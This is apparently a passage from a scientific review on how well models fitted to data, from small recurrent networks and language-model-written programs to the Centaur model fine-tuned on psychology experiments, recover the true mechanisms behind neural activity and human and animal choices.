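In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested what happens when no neurons are hidden, using a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. Its eyes send signals to the early pretectum, a brain area where activity fades slowly. The early pretectum drives the late pretectum, which responds at once and has no connections among its own units. The late pretectum then drives the neurons that control swimming. The researchers recorded all 36 units in these areas every millisecond.

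The researchers used a language model to write programs that predicted the activity, and a search procedure to keep improving the most accurate ones. They trained the programs on three patterns of visual motion and kept a fourth for testing.

In a test before the search, the true circuit without its visual input predicted the activity worse than a simple guess based on each unit's past average, because the circuit falls silent when nothing drives it. The correct mechanism could therefore lose to such a guess in a contest to predict brain activity from past activity alone. With the visual input restored, the circuit's error fell to the level of the computer's rounding errors.

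The best program from the search also received the visual input. On familiar stimuli its error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting models, but it did much worse on the fourth pattern. To see how it worked, the researchers calculated how a small change in each unit would affect the others. The program largely lacked the simulated fish's connections from the early to the late pretectum. Instead, its late pretectum units drove one another, which they never do in the simulated fish.

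This is much the same error as the false self-connection in the chain. Activity in the late pretectum persists because the area that feeds it changes slowly, so its recent activity is probably a good guide to what it will do next. A program can rely on that recent activity even when the recording includes the true source of the signal. Such errors can therefore occur without hidden neurons, although hidden neurons make them harder to avoid.

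The researchers then ran a second search in which they told the language model which connections existed, how the areas were arranged and what the inputs did, but not how strong any connection was or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The best program from this search recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections from the early to the late pretectum. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times lower than that of the first program, and its error in reproducing how the circuit recovers from a sudden disturbance was more than five times lower. It also predicted the response to the fourth pattern far better. The 50 best programs from each search showed the same difference.

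The wiring information had already ruled out connections within the late pretectum, so the second program did not discover their absence. It did recover the signs and strengths of the connections, which the wiring information did not reveal. In the orbit experiments, researchers used their knowledge of Newton's equation to obtain a Newtonian network. A wiring diagram is easier to get independently, since microscopists can trace the connections in tissue without knowing what the circuit computes. Lueckmann and colleagues expect a map of this kind for a real zebrafish larva whose brain activity researchers have already recorded. But their simulation provided complete recordings of a small circuit and all its inputs. They leave noisier and partial recordings, which are normal for a brain, to future work.

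### Digital twins of brain tissue

A digital twin of brain tissue is a model fitted to recordings from a particular brain or circuit. Digital twins appeal to researchers largely because they can be used to test many kinds of stimulation that would be slow, difficult or harmful in living tissue. But a twin with the wrong mechanism is most likely to fail when predicting the effects of stimulation.

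Suppose the tissue contains a chain of 100 stages and its twin is a line attractor. A pulse to the first stage takes about 100τ to pass through the tissue's chain, while a pulse to the 95th stage is gone after about 5τ. In the twin, any part of a pulse that matches the slow pattern persists, and the rest disappears quickly. The twin could reproduce ordinary activity almost perfectly and still badly mispredict how long a pulse's effect lasts.

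Qian and colleagues therefore consider perturbing the tissue directly the obvious way to check that a supposed attractor is real. They cite O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, who stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys with optogenetics, a technique that uses light to control genetically modified neurons. Models with low-rank connections captured how quickly the activity returned to its usual range of patterns, while models with unrestricted connections did not readily predict the response. Lueckmann and colleagues cite a similar result by Sourmpis and colleagues (2025), in which models that included biological knowledge did better on optogenetic perturbations than ordinary RNNs.

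These results support building known structure into a twin, but the choice of structure matters. Low-rank connections helped in the monkey study, but simulated low-rank circuits were among those whose student networks had false attractors. A restriction may also not match the real tissue. Wiring diagrams have an advantage here because they are measured separately, rather than chosen because a modeller prefers simple explanations.

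Researchers don't yet know how precisely they would have to target a perturbation to tell a line attractor from a chain. If they stimulate many stages of a chain at once, for example, some of the activity will persist for a long time, much as it would in a line attractor. A twin's hidden variables also may not correspond to particular neurons, so it can be unclear which change to the twin matches a given pulse of light in the tissue.

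Researchers can also use perturbations to train the model instead of saving them all for the final check. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, fitted models with a few hidden variables to data from circuits under stimulation. In their models, a stimulus sets a hidden variable to a new value, which removes its dependence on the past. They proved that, under certain conditions, two models that fit such data equally well can differ only in the order, scale and zero point of their hidden variables. Without interventions, a model could mix the true variables and fit just as well.

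One condition is that for any two hidden variables, some kind of stimulation affects one but not the other. Another is that different hidden states always produce different activity, apart from noise. The model must also be able to represent the true dynamics.

The team tested the method on simulations of three ways a brain circuit might make a decision. In the first, activity decays to a single resting state unless input sustains it. In the second, a line attractor accumulates the input. In the third, the circuit has two stable states and settles into one of them. All three can produce recordings that look the same. After training with interventions, nonlinear models recovered all three. Linear models recovered only the first two and merged the third circuit's two stable states into one.

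The published comparison of the three circuits shows the best of ten training runs, which the team picked by its similarity to the true dynamics. Nobody could pick a run that way for a real brain, because its true dynamics aren't known. For the circuit with two stable states, though, the nonlinear models' advantage was also statistically significant.

Tolle and colleagues also applied their models to recordings from monkeys and people who received electrical stimulation through electrodes. The models predicted responses to stimulation that was not in the training data. In a first demonstration on human data, this included stimulation at a site that the team had left out of training. This is a harder test than predicting ordinary activity, but it still compares only outputs, because nobody knows the true hidden variables in these brains. The proof also assumes that stimulation overrides a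 hidden variable, whereas a pulse in real tissue may just add to existing activity.

Training on data from interventions can't make up for a model that is too small. For example, a model with two hidden variables cannot contain a chain of 100 stages. Stimulating different stages of the chain could at least reveal the problem, because no single slow pattern would fit all the responses.

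## Small recurrent networks fitted to human and animal choices

Psychologists who study choices usually work from lists of what a person or animal chose and what reward followed, and they want to discover the strategy behind the choices. Some now fit small RNNs to these lists and try to read the strategy from the network. Unlike neuroscientists who simulate a circuit and know what a network trained to copy it should contain, these psychologists have no known answer to check against. To find out how far they can trust the result, they run recovery tests on simulated agents and occasionally compare a network with recordings from animals' brains.

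### How a network learns to predict choices

In a typical reward-learning task, the subject repeatedly chooses between two options, left and right, whose chances of giving a reward change without warning. One standard cognitive model, Q-learning, keeps a value Q for each option. After each trial, it moves only the chosen option's value a fraction α of the way towards the reward received. The probability of choosing left on the next trial depends on Q(left) − Q(right). Researchers fit the model by finding the learning rate α and one or two other parameters that make the subject's actual choices most probable.

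They fit an RNN in the same way, but its update is more flexible. After each trial the network receives the choice and the reward, updates its hidden variables and gives a probability for each option. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common type of RNN, each hidden variable h changes by

h ← (1 − w)h + wu

If w always equals α and u is the reward, this is the Q-learning update. In a GRU, though, w and u can both depend on the latest choice and reward and on all the hidden variables. The network can therefore learn faster after a surprise, forget options it hasn't chosen recently or tend to repeat its choices, even if no researcher thought to include these effects. *Disentangled behavioural representations* notes that RNNs, which make fewer assumptions about how people decide, often fit behaviour better than cognitive models do.

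Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, measured this advantage on 169,376 short games played by 1,392 people. Each game offers two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, and the player then makes either one free choice or six. The cognitive model predicts the first free choice with

P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ΔR + A·I + B)/η))

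where ΔR is the difference between the average payouts seen so far, B is a preference for one side and η is decision noise. A is a bonus for the less familiar machine, and I is 1 if that machine is on the left, −1 if it is on the right and 0 if both are equally familiar.

The team compared this model with seven networks, four of them recurrent. They scored each by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives the same probability every time and 1 for one that is always certain and right. The cognitive model scored 0.22. The networks scored from 0.31, for a GRU with only two hidden units, to 0.39. These scores mean that the cognitive model typically gave the player's actual choice a probability of 58%, and the networks gave it 62% to 65%.

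These networks received each player's identity. They predicted the player's choice correctly only about two percentage points more often than a cognitive model fitted to each player separately. Much of their advantage therefore came from assigning better probabilities to the choices. Without the players' identities, they were about as accurate as the cognitive model.

Luo and colleagues asked why players' choices become more variable when they have six left instead of one. Exploring is more useful with six left, and the cognitive model attributes the extra variability to noise. If the variability followed a hidden pattern, flexible networks should predict much of it. But the networks predicted about 82% of choices correctly in games with one free choice and 76% in games with six, and this six-point gap was almost the same as the cognitive model's. In players' first games the networks had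 a smaller gap, but only because they were less accurate than the cognitive model in games with one free choice.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the older model's simplicity can't explain all the extra variability, and that the rest is consistent with real randomness. They are firmer in their title than in their discussion, where they accept that the remaining gap doesn't prove the choices are random. The networks had no information about where players were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were. A good network's loss is an upper limit on the entropy of people's choices, but nobody knows how far below that limit the true entropy lies.

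The team didn't examine the networks' internal activity. Their better predictions show that the cognitive model leaves something out, but not what it is.

### Reading a strategy from a few units

A network with very few variables makes it easier to see how it works. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted GRUs to eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice as well as larger networks did, and outperformed more than 30 cognitive models. Predicting people's choices, in more complicated tasks, took 5 to 20 units. All these comparisons used trials held out of training, which matters because even a one- or two-unit network has 40 to 80 parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a cognitive model.

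In one task, two monkeys chose between an option that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30% of the time, and the two swapped partway through each block of trials. A one-unit network's whole state can be summed up by its current preference, expressed as log odds:

L = log [P(first option) / P(second option)]

The researchers plotted the change in L after each trial against its value before the trial, with separate curves for rewarded and unrewarded choices of each option. Different strategies give different curves. In the Q-learning model, repeated failures pull L towards 0, where the subject has no preference. A Bayesian subject who knows that exactly one option is currently good would treat a failure of one option like a success of the other, so repeated failures would push L past 0 towards the other option.

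The network fitted to a monkey's choices drifted towards 0 after failures, so it was closer to Q-learning. But its curves were bent in a way that Q-learning doesn't predict, which suggests that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was. None of the cognitive models included this dependence.

In a two-unit network, the value of an option that gave no reward drifted towards the value of the other option, rather than towards zero as modellers usually assume. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a Q-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did. So the pattern is in the monkey's choices, not just in the network. The network's states also settled onto a line, but this is weaker evidence about the monkey's brain, since networks fitted to simulated circuits can have line attractors that the circuits lack.

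The team ran recovery tests with simulated Q-learning and Bayesian agents. Tiny networks predicted these agents' choices as well as the models that generated them, and the best network had as many units as the agent had variables. But with real subjects, the number of units shows only how few variables are enough to predict the choices. A monkey that remembered its last five payoffs separately could choose almost exactly like one that kept a running value, and a one-unit network would predict both well. Choosing the smallest adequate network therefore favours simple explanations, whether or not the animal's strategy is simple.

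The evidence on people is less direct. A tiny network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from one subject before it predicted choices better than the cognitive models, but each person had completed only 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices, then trained a tiny network for each person to reproduce the large network's probabilities. They call the large network the teacher and the tiny one the student, but the workings of this teacher are unknown, unlike those of the teachers in simulated brain circuits. Because each tiny network copies the large network's predictions for a person, it may also copy habits that the large network learned from other people. Some of the patterns found in the tiny networks do seem to be in the human data, since adding them to the cognitive models improved those models.

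### Penalising a network for what it remembers

Another way to get a readable network is to make memory costly. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, gave a network five hidden variables, each with its own small network to update it. Every variable, and every input to an update, has to pass through a noisy channel called a bottleneck:

output = m × input + random noise of variance σ

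A bottleneck costs nothing when m is 0 and σ is 1, because its output is then pure noise and carries no information. The more information it lets through, the more it costs. The network minimises

total loss = prediction loss + β × cost of all the bottlenecks

so it keeps a piece of information only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the cost.

In the first recovery test, a simulated Q-learning agent made half a million choices between two options. Two of the network's five variables stayed open, and they closely followed the agent's Q(left) and Q(right). Each changed only after the agent chose the corresponding option.

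The second agent instead used an actor-critic strategy. It kept an average V of recent rewards across both options, and a preference Θ for one option over the other. It updated Θ by comparing the latest reward with V. The network again used two variables. One, like V, received only the rewards. The other, like Θ, received the choice, the reward and the first variable. The method also recovered the structure of a simulated agent that decided by adding up evidence.

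The penalty matters in these tests because predictions alone wouldn't have picked out the right variables. For example, a Q-learning agent could store the sum and the difference of its two values:

S = Q(left) + Q(right)

D = Q(left) − Q(right)

A network that stored S and D instead of Q(left) and Q(right) could recover either Q value and would make exactly the same choices. But it would need both S and D to update either one, whereas Q(left) and Q(right) can each be updated alone. Storing Q(left) and Q(right) needs less information, so the penalty favours it. The method would therefore still tend to find Q(left) and Q(right) even if the animal really stored S and D.

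The method is therefore most likely to recover the generating process when that process has a few variables with simple, mostly separate updates. Miller and colleagues expect it to struggle with much more complex tasks, perhaps because it would need too much data. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to a harder task with hidden structure, but the rules people use in that task are unknown.

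Across 20 real rats in a two-option task, networks with a small penalty predicted choices about as well as a much larger kind of RNN and slightly better than the best cognitive model. For one rat, networks fitted with three different penalties learned three different mechanisms. With the largest penalty, a single variable combined a search for rewards with a tendency to repeat choices. With the medium penalty, repetition had its own, slower variable. With the smallest, an even slower third variable changed how the other two were updated.

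Miller and colleagues say that the recovered model is not guaranteed to match the brain's mechanism, and treat their method as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers can test such a hypothesis in rats by silencing neurons and checking whether the rats' choices change as the network's choices do when the corresponding variable is set to zero. Jain (2025) describes another approach, fitting one model to behaviour and neural activity together, so that each limits how researchers can interpret the other.

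### Training on errors

Neuroscientists more often train an RNN to do a task as well as possible and then compare it with a brain. Ji-An and colleagues show why this can mislead. They trained a network to earn as much reward as possible in a task where each choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other. The trained network worked much like Bayesian inference, but animals in the same task did not. In several rats and mice, a reward after an unusual transition left the animal with almost no preference, which none of the cognitive models predicted.

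In *Setting Up for Failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to make realistic errors. In their task, the subject sees two coloured items in different positions. After a delay, a cue marks one position, and the subject reports the colour that was there. People and monkeys sometimes report the colour of the other item, which is called a swap error. People do this more often when the two items were close together.

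Experiments produce too few responses to train a network of this kind, so the researchers trained the networks on artificial responses instead. They generated these from a statistical model of swap errors, which they set by hand to follow the patterns found in experiments on humans and animals.

The usual training penalty, squared error, pushes a network towards one best guess. Radmard and colleagues instead adapted a method from diffusion models, which produce an image by removing random noise step by step. The network starts from a noisy answer and refines it. Over many trials, its answers fall near each of the two colours in the right proportions.

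The team then compared the networks' activity with recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques. In the monkeys, the average activity for different colours of one item formed a ring in a plane. The planes for the two items were at right angles before the cue and became parallel after it. Networks trained to make swap errors on 5–10% of trials showed the same sharp and lasting change. Neither networks trained to perform as well as possible nor networks trained by the diffusion method without swap errors fully reproduced it. The comparison used only trials with accurate answers, so training on errors had changed how the networks worked even when they answered accurately.

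A second group of networks also received the items' positions. Only the networks that made more swap errors for nearby items, rather than swapping at a constant rate, matched the monkeys' pattern. This is the study's closest test of its claim that fitting a few features of behaviour isn't enough, but the comparison is looser than the first because the monkeys saw items in only two fixed positions.

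Richer data leave fewer possible mechanisms. Suppose the correct colour is at 0° on a colour wheel, the other colour is at 90°, and a person swaps them on 10% of trials. The average error is 9°. A network that always answered 9° would have the same average error, but it would be blending the colours rather than confusing the items. The full set of responses rules out that network because 90% are at 0° and 10% are at 90°. Data on how swaps depend on the distance between the items would also rule out a network that picks the wrong item at random without using their positions.

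A match between the networks' planes and those in the monkeys' brains rules out more mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the networks have the same connections as the brains or follow the same steps. Experimenters could check the networks' prediction that swap errors are more common on trials in which the two planes are more closely aligned before the cue.

### Automated searches for cognitive models

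Language models can now write cognitive models as short programs, design experiments to compare them, recruit participants online and revise the programs. In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built such a system to study which of two coin-flip sequences looks more random to people. The system started with four theories from the psychological literature.

To test recovery, the researchers removed one of these theories, simulated responses with it and had the system search for it. The best program the system found consistently matched those responses more closely than any of the remaining starting theories did. The system also recovered some deliberately implausible theories, such as one in which sequences look more random if they contain more heads. The researchers scored recovery only on responses, so a program that produced the same responses by different steps would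 have counted as a complete success.

They also ran the system three times with human participants. Two runs ended with models in which people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. The third ended with a Bayesian model that compares how likely a fair coin is to produce the sequence with how likely a more regular process is to produce it, and adds a penalty for sequences that look too balanced. The winning models made similar predictions, with root-mean-square differences of at most about nine percentage points. On the combined data from all three runs, one of the prototype models predicted best. Prystawski and colleagues note that models with different internal structures can be hard to tell apart when they usually predict the same behaviour, even though the system picks sequences to distinguish between its models.

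A similar system, AutoCog, has separate scores for choices and process. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used it to study choices between two products rated by several experts of known reliability. They simulated three strategies. Take-the-best follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product over the other, tallying counts the experts who prefer each product, and the weighted-additive strategy gives more weight to more reliable experts. For data produced by each strategy, AutoCog started with the other two.

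Predictions of choices were scored by the mean squared error in how often each product was chosen. The error was 0.066 for the starting theories and 0.0025 for the better of the two theories that each run produced, which was statistically indistinguishable from the true strategy's error. To score process, another language model read each theory's description and code and rated how similar its decision rule was to the true one, with 1 meaning the same rule and 0.5 a recognisable variant. The average rating was 0.70 when the simulated choices contained no added noise, and 0.53 when coin flips replaced three quarters of them.

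The two results aren't directly comparable because the ratings cover both theories from each run, while the error of 0.0025 covers only the better one. A language model's assessment of two programs is also weaker evidence than a causal intervention. But the researchers checked some programs themselves. For four unusual strategies, including always alternating between the products, they found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs.

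One of AutoCog's theories about people shows how different processes can produce the same choices. In this theory, people weight each expert's opinion by the expert's reliability raised to some power. If the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the power is 5, the weights are about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08. Each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, so the most reliable expert who prefers one product always decides the outcome. Without noise, someone who adds up all four weighted opinions makes exactly the same choices as someone who uses take-the-best and stops at the first expert who prefers one product. Response times or eye movements might distinguish the two people.

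AutoCog also proposed that when experts give ratings from 0 to 5, people care more about a one-point difference low on the scale than high on it. Jagadish and colleagues tested this on new participants after registering their predictions. When one product was ahead by a point at the low end and the other by a point at the high end, people chose the first 58% of the time. This is good evidence for the pattern, but it doesn't show that, as the theory proposes, people convert each rating into a subjective value. They might instead compare the ratings as ratios, so that 2 against 1 looks like a bigger difference than 5 against 4.

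The simulated agents in these recovery tests follow one strategy throughout. The successful recoveries suggest that the methods would find such a strategy if a person used it and produced enough data. But real people may switch strategies during a task, or respond to something that nobody recorded, and a compact model could still predict their choices fairly well. Combining people's data makes such a mismatch between model and person harder to detect. AutoCog's fit to human choices, for example, uses proportions pooled over the 25 people in each experiment. If half of them used take-the-best and half weighed every expert, a theory in which everyone used an intermediate strategy might fit the pooled proportions just as well.

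## Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained one large network, Centaur, on 160 psychology experiments, whereas the small networks fitted to choices each learned a single task. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Several groups of cognitive scientists have since disputed what its predictions show about people.

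The process behind these choices is mostly unknown. Most of the evidence comes from changing Centaur's input and seeing how its predictions change. The evidence from its internal activity comes mainly from comparing that activity with brain scans.

### Training on 10 million choices

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on text. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on Psych-101, a dataset they had assembled. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks that include slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and learning to sort objects into categories.

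The team rewrote every experiment by hand in plain English. Each document covers one person's whole session. It begins with the instructions and then describes what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won or lost on each trial. Double angle brackets mark each response. Only these responses counted towards the loss during fine-tuning, so the network learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word their instructions.

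Retraining all 70 billion parameters would have been expensive. The team left them fixed and added a small correction to each layer, a technique called low-rank adaptation. If X is the input to a layer and W is its original table of parameters, the output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ has eight columns, L₂ has eight rows, and α sets the size of the correction. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain 128,000. Across the whole network, the new matrices added 0.15% to the number of parameters.

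Centaur's process is an adjusted version of one that Llama learned by predicting text, though a small correction in every layer can change a network's behaviour a lot.

### Predictions for new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training. For these people, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for cognitive models designed for each task. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur did better than the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared the two.

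The comparison was a little unfair to the cognitive models. Each used one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adjust its predictions using each person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that were increasingly unlike its training data. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other, and then asks an alien there for treasure. Psych-101 includes this game but not a version with flying carpets, on which Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for a cognitive model.

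The next test added a third slot machine to a familiar game. Centaur's loss was 0.42 and Llama's was 0.62. The cognitive model, which the team had fitted to the two-machine game, had a loss of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from guessing among three options. The last test used logic problems in the style of a law school entrance exam, a subject the team had deliberately left out of Psych-101. Centaur's loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92, and there was no suitable cognitive model to compare them with. Centaur predicted significantly better than Llama in five of six further experiments.

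These results make it unlikely that Centaur merely memorised responses to particular texts. But a shortcut can also carry over to new tasks if they share the regularity it relies on. Flying carpets and a third slot machine change what people choose between, but people still make a long series of choices, and each choice helps predict the next.

### Patterns in the sequence of choices

Suppose a person playing a two-button game switches buttons on one trial in ten. A rule that gives the previous button a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.325, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. The rule uses no information about the game, its rewards or its instructions.

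Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies of this kind. They retested the model with inputs that separated the task from the history of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the input described no task, and in other tasks it did worse than them without the choice history. They conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

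Binz and colleagues themselves found similar evidence in two experiments where they could estimate a noise ceiling, a limit on how well anyone can predict a response from the problem alone. Centaur performed well above this limit, which was possible because it also used patterns across a person's responses. When the team had it predict each response independently, its performance dropped to about half of the ceiling, no better than the cognitive models. In these two experiments, then, Centaur's whole advantage over those models seems to come from using the person's response history.

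Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the history contains. One of the two experiments asked people to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Someone who has taken the early reward five times will probably take it again, and the reason may be a stable dislike of waiting. It would be reasonable for Centaur to use those five choices to predict the next one. Its process would still differ from the person's, because impatient people don't need to consult their earlier choices to make the next one.

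A tendency to repeat choices can also be part of the process that produces behaviour. The networks fitted to rats' choices had a separate variable for this tendency, which improved their predictions. A cognitive model without such a variable can predict less accurately than Centaur because it leaves out a real habit, even if it describes everything else correctly. So Xie and Zhu's result casts doubt on the idea that Centaur predicts better because it has a better account of each task, but it doesn't show that all the patterns Centaur uses are irrelevant to how people choose.

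### Removing or replacing the instructions

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested how much Centaur depends on the instructions. They prepared three altered versions of the documents:

- **No instructions:** they deleted the instructions and kept the record of each trial.
- **Choices only:** they deleted everything except the person's responses, leaving a bare series of letters.
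- **A misleading order:** they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J whenever the opening brackets of a response appeared, whatever else the text contained.

They used the four tasks in which Centaur had done best. In the gardening task, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens and accept or reject each tree. The others were a multiple-cue judgment task, a bandit task (choosing between options with unknown payoffs) in which nearby options had similar payoffs, and a task in which people learn from rewards across several related problems.

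Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models in all four tasks when it had no instructions or was given the misleading instruction. In both conditions, it also beat Llama, which had not been fine-tuned, in two tasks. Given only the series of letters, Centaur beat the cognitive models in two tasks.

Centaur did best with the intact text in all of these comparisons. The p-value was 0.006 for the difference between the intact text and the text without instructions in the multiple-cue task, and below 0.001 for every other difference. So the passages that were altered affect its predictions. Liu and Ding suggest that the intact text may have helped partly because it resembled the documents in the fine-tuning data.

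They conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. They compare it with language models that learn to pick "all of the above" in reading tests because that option is often correct. Their results on the three tests fit this explanation, but each result also has another explanation.

The record without instructions still describes the trees, the gardens, the key the person pressed and the points they won or could have won, so an intelligent reader could work out most of the game from a few trials. Liu and Ding added the other two conditions partly to avoid this problem.

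The bare series of letters removes that possibility, so a network that beats a cognitive model when given only those letters must be using something other than the task. But Liu and Ding are too strict in expecting performance to fall to chance. Even someone who understood the task perfectly could use a person's habit of repeating or alternating keys to predict their choices when nothing else was available. The result shows that Centaur can use such habits, but its performance dropped, so it normally uses other information too.

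The order to output J is the most striking test, and also the hardest to interpret. A person who received this order and obeyed it would press J every time. But the responses recorded after it come from people who never received it and who pressed other keys as well. Centaur has to predict the next response in that record. After dozens of responses made without regard to the order, the best prediction is that the person will continue in the same way. If half the responses were J and Centaur gave J a probability of 99%, its average loss would be about 2.3, far worse than guessing. A network might therefore disregard the order even if it understood it perfectly.

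A fairer test would give people the same instructions and compare their responses with Centaur's. It could also look at the first response, before the record contradicts the instructions.

These tests show which parts of the input are enough for good predictions, but not how Centaur makes those predictions. Without the instructions, Centaur might infer the task from the trials, follow a pattern in the key presses, recognise an experiment similar to one in Psych-101, or combine all three. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to intervene on the activity that represents the instructions or the previous key. Binz and colleagues leave the study of how Centaur processes information to future work. They suggest using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

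### Running Centaur on its own choices

In the tests described so far, Centaur made every prediction from a real person's history. Namazova and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, using its own earlier choices and their results as the history for each new trial.

The first test was close to a recovery test. A simulated agent chose between two slot machines, using the running-value update with a learning rate of 0.5. The first machine paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped. Centaur predicted the agent's choices better than Llama did. But when Centaur played by itself, it responded only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it kept choosing the same machine. Llama's own play looked more like the agent's.

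Namazova and colleagues use a simple repetition rule to show how this can happen. If an agent usually repeats its last choice, the rule is wrong only when the agent switches, so it predicts fairly well. But when the rule makes the choices itself, it keeps choosing the same machine even after that machine stops paying out. Centaur is more than a repetition rule, but a strong tendency to predict repetition could cause the same problem. Each repeated choice would make the next repetition more likely, until Centaur was predicting from a history that the agent would hardly ever produce and that training had barely covered. Similarly, the small errors of the networks that forecast orbits grew once their predictions became their inputs.

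The second test used the game with either one free choice or six, in which people explore more when they have six. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a cognitive model did, but it didn't show this effect when it played the game itself. Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for the same kind of game, in which Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and gave about as much weight as people did to exploring the less familiar machine. Both findings can be right, because a player can earn an average score while exploring at the wrong times. Binz and colleagues compared overall scores and the weight given to exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur picked the better machine at each stage of the shorter and longer games.

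The third test was a card-sorting task from outside Psych-101, in which the rule for sorting changes without warning. Centaur predicted people's choices less accurately than a cognitive model did. When it did the task itself, it stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do.

Of the three tests, the first gives the strongest evidence about process, because the agent's rule is known. It shows that Centaur's probabilities differ from the agent's on the histories Centaur creates. But because it compares only outputs, it doesn't show whether Centaur keeps a running value and uses it badly, or keeps no running value.

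### Limits that people have and Centaur lacks

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur isn't subject to the most basic constraints on human thought, such as forgetting and being able to keep only a few items in mind. They say that simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions can therefore make it behave in wildly implausible ways. They also criticise Binz and colleagues for never putting it through severe tests, meaning tests of the particular effects that psychologists use to choose between theories.

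A predictor might lack these limits because a transformer can refer back to anything in its input, and documents in Psych-101 run to about 32,000 tokens. Suppose the memory experiments in a training set never use lists of more than ten digits. A network that can copy lists of any length but imitates human mistakes on lists of up to ten would have the same loss as a network with a limited memory. The two would differ only on longer lists. A cognitive model with a fixed capacity would predict that people fail to repeat 50 digits even if nobody had ever tested it.

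In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) also point out that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. If a dataset contained such behaviour, though, Centaur's training method could probably fit it just as well. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. In a game about anticipating other players, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player only 35% of the time, much as human participants had. But this result concerns the network after training on human data, whereas Orr and colleagues object to the training method, which would have produced a different network from different data.

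Orr and colleagues also observe that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same experiment. In one task, people saw a colour on a screen and had to press a button quickly or hold back. Centaur reads a sentence saying that a colour appeared and that the person pressed a key after, for example, 381 milliseconds. Orr and colleagues imagine giving people this written version, in which they would read about 135,000 trials and then fill in the missing responses in another 15,000. Even if people did this well, it is hard to believe they would use the same process that stops them from pressing a button.

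The same caution applies to Binz and colleagues' finding on response times. People generally take longer when several responses are likely, so the team used the spread of Centaur's probabilities to predict people's response times. The predictions accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the cognitive models and 75% for Llama. The statistical model also took account of differences between groups in the data, so the spread doesn't explain all of that 87%. The result shows that Centaur's uncertainty tracks people's, but it isn't evidence that Centaur takes longer over hard choices, since the network performs the same number of steps for every token.

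### Comparing Centaur's activity with brain scans

Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur's internal activity predicted activity in people's brains. They used existing scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in either the flying-carpet version or an abstract version of the two-step task. The scans were made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity.

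The researchers gave Centaur each person's session as text and recorded the activity of its layers before every choice and after every result. They compressed each layer's activity into a shorter list of numbers, z, that kept 95% of its variation. They also averaged the scan over each of about 100 brain regions. For every person and region, they then fitted a formula

predicted brain activity = b · z + c

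to two blocks of the scan and tested it on a third. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured activity, averaged over regions.

Centaur's internal activity predicted human neural activity better than Llama's at every layer compared, and both did better than the internal variables of a cognitive model. Centaur had not been trained on brain data, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning on behaviour had brought its representations closer to human neural activity.

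The formula is a probe, so a high score doesn't show that the network and the brain use the information in the same way. The researchers fitted a separate formula for each person and brain region, so a high score doesn't require particular parts of Centaur to correspond to particular parts of the brain.

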